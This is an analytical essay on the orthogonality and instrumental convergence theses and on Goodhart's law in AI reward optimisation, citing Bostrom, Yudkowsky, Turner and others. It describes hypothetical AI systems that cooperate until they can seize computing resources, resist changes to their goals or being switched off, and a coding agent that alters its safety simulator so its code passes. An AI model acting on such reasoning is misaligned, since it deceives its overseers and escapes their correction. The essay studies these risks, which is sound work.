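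In another essay from 2008, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect moral argument would fail to move some minds. Because a mind is a physical system, if one mind reads the argument and gives its money to the poor, an engineer could in principle build another that is identical except for a small added part that makes it follow every step and still keep the money. This shows that such a mind is possible, but not that any realistic way of building minds would produce one.

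The young Yudkowsky thought intelligence obviously had a lot to do with ethics, since nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. He was partly right, because an agent that can't foresee how its acts affect others can't be reliably considerate. But a con artist also needs to understand what other people want, so intelligence may be necessary for acting well but not sufficient.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length plan for deliberately giving an AI good goals. The title of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows how seriously he later took the earlier error.

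### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the idea its usual name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, begins by warning against assuming that an artificial mind would resemble a human one. People see a vast difference between the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, but their brains are nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. The argument then goes as follows:

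1. "Intelligence" here means roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.
2. An agent can use that skill in the service of any goal. It could search for the best plan to cure a disease or the best plan to count the grains of sand on a beach.
3. Intelligence and final goals can therefore be the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent.
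4. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis. (Lines are orthogonal when they meet at right angles.)

Bostrom says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself won't stay intelligent for long.

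The argument depends mostly on its definition of intelligence. If the definition had included wisdom or good judgement about ends, the second step would fail. Bostrom chose the narrow definition because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can have enormous effects on the world whether or not philosophers would call it fully rational.

The thesis fits well with Hume's view that reason cannot supply ends, but Bostrom denies that it depends on Hume. He describes three ways the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can motivate a person without any desire.

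- A strong enough standing desire could override the belief. An agent might feel some pull from its belief that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel, because it wants something else more.
- A very intelligent agent might never form the belief. It could be brilliant at physics and strategy without acquiring any moral beliefs of the motivating kind.
- Engineers might build a system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires. It could still search effectively for ways to bring about some outcome.

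He uses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to distinguish intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone. His indifference is a bare fact about him and doesn't rest on any strange theory about Tuesdays.

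Parfit thought it irrational for a man to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and most people would probably agree. But the man could still be excellent at planning. He would book every painful operation for a Tuesday, find the best surgeon and get the lowest price. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because his thesis requires only that such a man can be intelligent. He makes a similar argument about moral facts. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a good planner might lack a faculty needed for full understanding.

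Bostrom clarifies in a footnote that he is claiming most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, not that engineers would find it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whichever goal they chose. The thesis also doesn't assign a probability to any goal, so the fact that a goal is possible is no reason to expect a superintelligence to have it.

### Why different goals lead to similar means

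Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, says that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means. Some of a superintelligence's behavior might therefore be predictable even if, as the orthogonality thesis says, it could have almost any final goal. Bostrom credits the idea of instrumental convergence to two 2008 papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. He disliked the word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with their other plans, but this isn't normally called a drive.

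Bostrom lists five such means and gives exceptions to each.

| Means | Why it helps with many goals | When an agent might not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal | It can make exact copies of itself, so losing one matters little |
| Keeping its present goals | A future self with other goals would stop pursuing these | Others will only trust it if it adopts a new goal that they can check |
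| Better reasoning | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Developing and learning to use it costs too much |
| More resources | It can build and calculate more | Rivals already hold them |

The second row bears on the hope that a clever machine would improve its own values. Suppose a system wants only to calculate digits of pi, and it considers rewriting itself to care about human welfare. It has to judge this change by its current goal, and by that standard the change is bad because the system would calculate fewer digits. Yudkowsky has made the same point about a good agent. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. On this argument, greater intelligence helps an agent protect its goals, whether they are good or bad.

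Even an agent with a modest goal may seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility would keep checking as long as doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

### How the two theses reverse the premise

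If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a system cares about people. If instrumental convergence is also true, a system that doesn't care about people will often have reason to take things they need. A more intelligent one will be better at recognizing this and at taking them, so greater capability makes the outcome worse for everyone else. An agent that wanted people to flourish would have the same reasons to seek resources, but greater capability would then make the outcome better for them.

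Bostrom's argument also explains why good behaviour by a weaker system may be poor evidence about a stronger one. Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it can calculate 100 units of them by cooperating with its operators. If it seized the world's computers it could calculate 10,000 units, but if it tried and failed, the operators would switch it off and it would calculate none. When its chance of success is *p*, an attempt yields 10,000 × *p* units on average, so it will cooperate until *p* passes 1 per cent. While its chance is 0.5 per cent, the system is useful, and making it slightly more capable makes it slightly more useful. But if engineers raise its chance to 5 per cent, it will try to seize the computers, even though its goal has not changed.

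The example depends on how much the system gains from extra resources. If seizing every computer would bring it only 101 units instead of 100, it would need a 99 per cent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. The argument for reversing the premise is therefore strongest for goals that more resources always help to achieve, and it requires that the system could win.

### Whether the argument uses two meanings of "intelligence"

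In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that people who fear superintelligence rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". They mean general intelligence, the kind that lets people think about any subject, when they argue that AI will surpass people and escape their control, but instrumental intelligence when they argue that a superintelligence could pursue a worthless goal. Müller and Cannon say general intelligence should include the ability to reflect on goals, so a superintelligence that had it might drop a worthless goal. They see less reason to expect a superintelligence with only instrumental intelligence to overpower humanity.

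Defenders of the risk argument can use the instrumental meaning of "intelligence" throughout. To take control from people, a system would have to predict what they will do, persuade them, write software, and perhaps design weapons, all of which involve choosing means to an end. It might also need to think about goals, including its own, but it could do so without being moved to change them. A spy, for example, can understand very well why her hosts consider her mission wicked, and that understanding will help her carry it out.

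This reply seems right about possibility. But Müller and Cannon are right that people shift between the two meanings, and that a broad word makes the step from "very good at some tasks" to "able to take over the world" look easier than it is. How much intelligence could achieve is a separate dispute.

### Moral truth and superwisdom

Some moral realists, who believe there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, expect a capable enough mind to discover those facts and act on them. But clever people have not reliably been good. Darwin was humane, while Wernher von Braun built rockets for the Nazis and then for the United States. A realist can answer that neither man was close to superintelligent, and that their examples show only that a little extra intelligence makes little difference.

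A moral realist who denies that intelligence and goals are independent needs three claims to be true. There must be moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and every agent that discovers them must be moved enough to act on them. Many philosophers accept the first. The third is much harder to defend, because people seem able to know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and the realist has to say that they don't really know it. But if "really knowing" includes being moved, the realist still has to show that a superintelligence would really know moral facts.

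Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a more careful version. He argues that engineers couldn't write a complex final goal into a program by hand, so a superintelligence would have to learn it, and therefore reason about what its goals are. It would also see that there is no sharp line between its own future goals and those of other agents. Reasoning about how these goals fit together could therefore turn out to be ethical reasoning.

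Petersen's first step is plausible, since developers now train systems instead of writing their goals in code. But fitting goals together doesn't require giving other agents' goals any weight. Kant's poisoner could make his attitudes fit together by going through with the murder. A chess player works out her opponent's aims in detail to defeat them.

The strongest claim of this kind in the recent debate appears in *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem*, posted online in 2025 in reply to an article by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. The critique relies on a 190-page "Superwisdom Thesis", the thesis that an AI which keeps improving itself necessarily becomes wise and will not pursue human extinction. The word "necessarily" makes this very hard to defend, because a single possible agent that improves its planning and keeps its old goal would refute it. Bostrom's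 argument about protecting goals explains why an agent might do that. A weaker claim, that many self-improving systems would become wiser, would avoid this objection but would need evidence about how real systems develop.

### Whether goals can be detached from intelligence

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that there is a pure intelligence to which an engineer could attach a goal. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that rationality can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape how people think and what they want. She has also questioned whether a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see that nobody wants it to harm people to make paperclips.

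Her point about common sense is a good objection to the literal-minded genies in Wiener's essay, and language models do usually grasp what people mean. But a system can understand what someone meant without making it its goal, just as a tax lawyer may use her knowledge of what the legislature intended to find a loophole. Rob Bensinger made this distinction in a 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

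Mitchell's larger claim is about how minds actually work. Evidence from humans supports it, since people with damage to brain areas involved in emotion often make terrible decisions. It is less clear that the claim applies to machines. The software agents that produced the Navier–Stokes proof had no human body or childhood, but they learned from human writing and may have picked up some human attitudes from it. So Mitchell could be right that intelligence and values come together in the systems people know how to build, even if Bostrom is right that other combinations are possible.

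Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more technical objection in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). Taylor thinks real minds don't fit the usual picture of an agent, which neatly separates beliefs, which improve as the agent becomes more intelligent, from values, which stay the same.

One reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are independent is that intelligence changes the concepts in which an agent's values are expressed. A farmer whose final goal is to please the rain god may learn enough meteorology to conclude that there is no rain god. He can't pursue his goal as before, and the goal doesn't settle whether he should now care about rain, his ancestors' customs or something else. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might have to translate its goals when its understanding of the world changes. Taylor treats this as a serious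 problem for the claim that goals and intelligence vary freely.

Another reason is that the same behaviour can fit more than one combination of beliefs and values. Suppose a relief agency's program has to send a town either umbrellas or sunhats. It might assign equal probability to rain and sun, and value umbrellas in the rain at 2 and sunhats in the sun at 1. Umbrellas then score 1 and sunhats ½. Or it might value both at 1 and put the chance of rain at two-thirds, so that umbrellas score ⅔ and sunhats ⅓. Umbrellas score twice as high as sunhats in both cases, so an observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the program has unusual values or unusual beliefs.

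Taylor's arguments count against a strong form of the thesis, on which growing intelligence doesn't affect goals at all, but they don't support the assumption that greater capability yields better outcomes. She also rejects the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals. The farmer's new goal depends on what he learns, but nothing guarantees that it will be better.

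### Whether selection favours some goals

Even if every combination of goals and intelligence is possible, competition between agents will make some more common than others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and armies will favour AI systems that are good at gaining influence. If one company's trading system never deceives anyone and a rival's system deceives customers without getting caught, the rival may take over the market, and other companies will copy its system.

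The traits that selection favours depend on who does the selecting. Wolves that approached human camps became dogs, partly because people kept the friendly ones and drove off or killed the others. Customers, courts and regulators may likewise favour AI systems that treat people well, if they can tell which ones do. If they can't, they will favour systems that appear to treat people well, including deceptive ones.

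This objection is important because it concerns the systems that people will actually build, in which goals and capability could be correlated even if they are independent in principle. A defender of the premise would still have to show that competition selects for good goals, and Hendrycks expects it to select against them.

### How far instrumental convergence goes

Some formal work supports instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, that in certain simple environments keeping options open is optimal for most possible objectives. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either press a button that leads to one outcome or open a door that leads to a choice of nine others. If its ranking of the ten outcomes is random, its favourite will be behind the door nine times out of ten. If the button switches the agent off, most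 possible agents will avoid it, even though none has survival as a final goal.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He too imagined agents with randomly chosen desires and asked whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others. He found three such biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's present desires, and choices that give the agent more choices later. He did not find a bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as resource acquisition or self-improvement. Gallow concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

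Defenders of convergence can answer that people will not choose an AI system's desires at random. A company will want its system to finish long projects despite obstacles, and money, computing power and time help with most such projects. This is a fair point, but it replaces a claim about almost all possible goals with a claim about the goals companies are likely to give their systems. Critics can also reply that companies can choose goals that need few resources or little time.

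In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may often be of little help in predicting what an agent will do. Whether a judge is more powerful than a newspaper owner, for example, depends on what each wants to bring about, so without knowing an agent's goals we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. This is less of a problem when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is a weak guide to how the systems people use for ordinary work will behave, though a better one to the extreme case that worried Bostrom.

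### How probable are bad goals?

The objections don't refute the basic orthogonality thesis. An agent can be very good at getting what it wants while wanting something worthless or terrible, so capability doesn't guarantee good goals. This is enough to rule out the view, which the young Yudkowsky held, that superintelligence would automatically be good. But it doesn't show that a superintelligence would probably be bad, and people who infer that from the thesis alone make a mistake similar to the one they criticise.

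People often argue that AI would be dangerous by counting possible goals. They reason that only a tiny fraction of the goals a mind could have leave room for human welfare, so a mind with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be dangerous. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this argument in a 2024 post, *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. They pointed out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything useful. Far more possible networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet training regularly finds networks that succeed on both. The danger depends on which goals training tends to produce, and counting the possible goals doesn't settle that.

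Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a different argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think training will produce systems whose goals are related to what their developers rewarded but not the same. Similarly, natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants drink soda with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. This argument is better than the counting argument because it describes how the wrong goal could arise. But it relies on an analogy with natural selection, which had no plan for what people should want and no way to check, whereas developers can inspect a system, test it and train it again.

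Bostrom thought in 2012 that a superintelligence that valued only digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. If programmers had to write the goal down, he was surely right, because nobody can define human welfare in a few lines of code. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward them for behaving as people want. With these methods, it might be quite difficult to make a capable system that cares only about pi, and fairly easy to make one that talks sensibly about human welfare. Researchers have to test whether such a system also cares about human welfare, and whether it keeps caring as it becomes more capable.

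## Goodhart's law and the mathematics of optimising a proxy, 1975–2026

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems goals that resemble, but don't quite match, what developers rewarded. How much this mismatch matters depends on how hard the agent optimises and how the proxy differs from the true objective. Economists and social scientists encountered this problem in human institutions long before AI researchers did.

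In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, described what became known as Goodhart's law. British officials had relied on a statistical relationship between interest rates and the demand for money, which broke down in the early 1970s. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, quotes Goodhart's conclusion that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then popularised it. Strathern's 1997 version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

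The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors by their pupils' test scores. The contractors reportedly taught the answers to particular test questions.

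Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo wanted customers to rely on it for all their financial needs. They used the number of products per customer as a proxy, with a target of eight. In 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million. Its staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards without customers' permission, and the bank had dismissed some 5,300 people over such practices. A wider review in 2017 raised the estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts. Managers could not tell from the number of products whether an employee who met the target was good at finding out what customers needed or good at opening accounts without their knowledge.

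### Four ways for a measure to fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four versions of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Garrabrant had earlier illustrated them with basketball.

- **Regressional.** The proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing by the proxy partly means choosing for its errors. A team that drafts players on height alone gets very tall players, but not the best ones.
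- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. A boy who notices that basketball players are tall won't grow by taking up the game.
- **Adversarial.** Someone manipulates the proxy, as when players lie about their height.

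Causal failures are easy to produce in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. More informative answers tend to be longer, but developers who reward length get longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

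Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because a system's behaviour may change sharply as it scales up. A team that has only measured people under 2.2 metres has no data on what happens at 2.7 metres. Regressional failures are milder, and simple arithmetic shows that an agent subject to them can still benefit from more capability.

### Random error

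Suppose a foundation can fund one research project. A panel gives each application a score equal to the project's true value plus a random error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the foundation picks the highest score among 10 applications, the winner on average scores about 2.2 and has a true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 applications, the winner scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. Value and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of a high score.

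The foundation is disappointed in both cases, and more so with 1,000 applications, but it still gets a better project by searching more widely. This remains true if the panel is much less accurate. If its errors are three times as spread out as the values, only a tenth of a high score reflects real value. The top-scoring project is then worth about 0.5 with 10 applications and about 1.0 with 1,000.

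*Embedded Agency* suggests Bayes' rule as a simple remedy for this kind of failure. In the original example, the foundation should halve every score before relying on it, which doesn't change which project wins. But if the panel judges some fields less reliably than others, the foundation should discount scores in those fields more heavily, and it may then choose a different project.

Strathern's wording is too strong for this case. The scores remain a useful measure after the foundation starts selecting by them, although they overstate the true values.

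### Rare but enormous errors

Now suppose that one score in a thousand contains an error large enough to outweigh everything else, and that these errors vary in size. Whenever at least one application has such an error, the one with the largest error wins, and its true value is only average.

| Applications | True value of the winner, ordinary errors only | True value of the winner, with rare enormous errors |
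|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The foundation does best with about a hundred applications. With ten thousand, it almost certainly picks one whose high score is an error, and it does no better than choosing at random.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. Personal wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

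*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied the same idea to language models. Developers who train a model on human feedback usually build a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and train the language model to score well on it. They also penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, which they usually measure by KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the original model's, averaged over the new model's answers.

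The penalty can fail badly if the rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a certain useless answer once in 100 million replies, and the reward model mistakenly assigns that answer a reward of a million. If the new model gives it once in 10,000 replies, its average reward rises by about 100, but users get no benefit. The other 9,999 replies are the same as before, so the KL divergence stays below 0.001.

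Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift from the original model and no gain in true value. They also found that if the penalty on drift is replaced with a rule that accepts any option scoring above a threshold, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average as the threshold rises. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and there is no upper limit on how valuable an option can be, the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold.

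They then tested two fairly small open reward models by examining the scores of 30,000 random strings and 16,000 passages written by a language model, and by searching directly for text with unusually high rewards. The results mostly looked light-tailed. Using the best text they found in 1 per cent of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, so it would have been a poor way to exploit the reward model.

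This is mildly reassuring about those reward models, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. It doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors are related to value in practice.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Suppose the panel judges excellent and terrible projects perfectly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 about mediocre ones, those worth between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Even so, nearly all the very high scores go to mediocre projects with large positive errors, so the winner's expected value can't exceed 1 however high the threshold. (They give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better mediocre projects need smaller errors to reach the threshold.) *The Strong,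 Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence.

### Goods that the measure leaves out

In the examples so far, the foundation chooses among projects that already exist. An agent that can change the world can also raise its score by taking resources away from anything that doesn't count towards it.

Suppose a school has ten hours a week to divide between arithmetic, which the government tests, and reading, which it doesn't. The test counts only *a*, the hours of arithmetic, but the true value of the timetable is √*a* + √*b*, where *b* is the hours of reading. Each extra hour of a subject therefore helps less than the one before.

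| Hours of arithmetic | Hours of reading | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A school that starts with one hour of arithmetic benefits from pursuing higher test scores until it teaches five hours. After that, each hour moved from reading to arithmetic harms reading more than it helps arithmetic, so a head teacher who is better at finding hours to move will do more damage. An inspector who looked only at the first few years would conclude, correctly for that period, that the test was working well.

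In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) observe that AI research typically relies on the "often unstated" assumption that better optimisation will produce more value for the person the system serves. This is almost word for word the assumption this report examines. They accept it when the objective covers everything that person cares about, and study the general case in which the objective leaves something out.

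In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives an objective that covers only some of them and improves it step by step, within physical limits that force trade-offs. If the robot's progress settles down, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. They also prove that the person eventually ends up worse off by any amount one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes, if two conditions hold:

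1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, as in the school, are one way for this to happen.
2. Some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Reading hours can't go below zero, so the school's loss stops at 3.16. A country's peace or its drinking water may have much further to fall.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (2020) uses a website that recommends content as its main example. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, but their squares can add up to at most 100 because users have limited attention. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, the total can rise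 to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system can keep increasing revenue and engagement until each reaches about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, which reduces the total to about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that improving its objective could only do good, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. For example, the government could switch from testing arithmetic to testing reading once the school had reached five hours. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. The first version of the website's system might meet these conditions, but Bostrom's argument about goal preservation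 gives some reason to doubt that a much more capable system would.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how detailed an agent's objective would have to be to avoid these problems. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, and assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

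Marklund and colleagues use an uninformed policy as their baseline, meaning behaviour that contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. A humanoid robot with random settings in its neural network will fall over and lie there. It is useless but harmless, because doing serious damage takes skill. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective is far more dangerous, since it may rearrange the world into a state that satisfies the objective but suits nobody. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between these two robots' levels of performance.

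One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective penalises outages and rewards code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors shut down equipment to protect it, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A less competent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

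The main theorem is that a safe objective must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designer's true preferences, where *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. A capable agent has some chance of bringing about each outcome it might aim for, averaged over possible environments, and *p* is the highest of these average chances.

An example helps explain the division by *p*. A traveller sends her driver a list of restaurants she would enjoy, without knowing which will be open. If each has a one in fifty chance of being open, she has to list about fifty to expect one to be open. That chance corresponds to *p*, and *D* corresponds to the information she needs to give for each restaurant.

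How alarming the result is depends on the values of *D* and *p*. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, and maximising an arbitrary objective would achieve 0.001 on the same scale, including an allowance for variability. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not obviously out of reach for a company that trains models on much of the internet. If *p* is a million times smaller, the objective needs 500 terabytes.

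Marklund and colleagues suggest a far higher figure for the coding agent. They say that fully describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much smaller than the number needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits. Their estimate therefore seems to assume that safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that.

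The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so knowing how much the designer values one outcome doesn't help predict how much they value any other. People's preferences clearly aren't independent in this way. An operator who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday, and a traveller who enjoys one Thai restaurant will probably enjoy the next. If preferences follow patterns, a short description can capture them across a huge number of outcomes.

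Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption. It sorts outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are unrelated. The traveller now likes either every Thai restaurant or none, so she can list cuisines. If fifty Thai restaurants each have an independent one in fifty chance of being open, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is open, and she needs to list only a few cuisines. But if they all close on the same days, the chance that any is open is only one in fifty, and she has to list about fifty cuisines.

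Marklund and colleagues think the coding agent's situation resembles the second case, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is reasonable for nearly identical outcomes, but less convincing for a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which a capable agent could bring about in many different ways. Theorem 2 also still assumes that the groups are unrelated, whereas one simple preference, such as not wanting people to die, affects almost all of them. The two theorems show that a safe objective could be infeasible to specify, but they don't show that this would be true for a real AI system.

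The third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, doesn't require independent rewards. It applies to an agent that trades off its proxy score against staying close to uninformed behaviour. If some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that beats the uninformed baseline, however little information the designer can convey. When the conditions of the main theorem also hold, a very capable agent with so little information falls below the safety threshold. Limited capability is then better than either none or a great deal, as it was for the school. The law doesn't identify the right amount of optimisation, and the proxy that works may not be the one the designer has.

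### When a proxy is safe to optimise

There is a simple condition under which even unlimited optimisation does little harm. Let U(a) be the proxy score of a policy *a* and W(a) its true value, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε on every policy open to the agent. Then an agent that finds the policy with the highest proxy score loses at most 2ε of true value:

1. Call the agent's choice *c* and the truly best policy *b*.
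2. The proxy overstates the choice by at most ε, so W(c) ≥ U(c) − ε.
3. The agent chose *c* because nothing scores higher, so U(c) ≥ U(b).
4. The proxy understates the best policy by at most ε, so U(b) ≥ W(b) − ε.
5. Together these give W(c) ≥ W(b) − 2ε.

If the foundation's panel were never wrong by more than 3 points, a project worth 80 might score 77 and lose narrowly to one worth just over 74. The foundation would lose almost 6 points, and it could never lose more than 6, however many applications it received.

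This is the best mathematical support for the premise when the objective is imperfect. Good's theorem covers only the agent's own utilities, but under this condition new options can't reduce the true value of the result by more than 2ε. The condition isn't necessary, since the foundation gained from a wider search even though normal errors have no upper limit. But without it, or some other information about the errors, we can't rule out a large loss.

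The bound must hold for every policy, including the new ones that greater capability usually makes available to the agent. If a school can only rearrange its timetable, its test may measure pupils' knowledge fairly accurately. If the school also learns how to get the questions in advance, it has a new policy under which test results differ greatly from pupils' knowledge.

### Agreement on the tested cases

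Developers can't check every policy, so they check a sample. Suppose they test a proxy on a million randomly chosen policies and it is accurate on all of them. They can then be about 95 per cent confident that it is badly wrong on fewer than three in a million. But if the agent can choose among a trillion policies, the proxy could still be badly wrong on up to three million of them. A random choice would almost never land on one of these, but an optimiser selects for high scores, so it tends to pick any policy that the proxy greatly overrates.

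*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves several results of this kind. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent could agree with people on the first three and value the crash at 1. It would pass any test that required agreement on only three-quarters of the settings, and then cause the crash. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and a guarantee that the agent agreed with people on all but one of them would still not rule out a crash.

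More generally, they show that in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a proxy that is allowed any error can be catastrophic, meaning that it leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst state. If people consider some states perfect, the designers can make more mistakes before this becomes possible, because a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other.

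When the possible states of the world are continuous, no accuracy test on a random sample can guarantee that the proxy's highest-scoring state is a good one. The proof starts with the true values and adds a very narrow spike at the worst possible state, which gives that state the highest score. A test can require the proxy to match the true values within any tolerance, on any proportion of cases short of all of them, and a proxy with a narrow enough spike will still pass. Average accuracy therefore can't establish the 2ε bound, which requires the error to be at most ε at every state.

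Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include everything people care about but weight it differently than people do. They describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Optimising such a proxy can lead to any state in which improving one thing makes another worse, including whichever of those states people like least.

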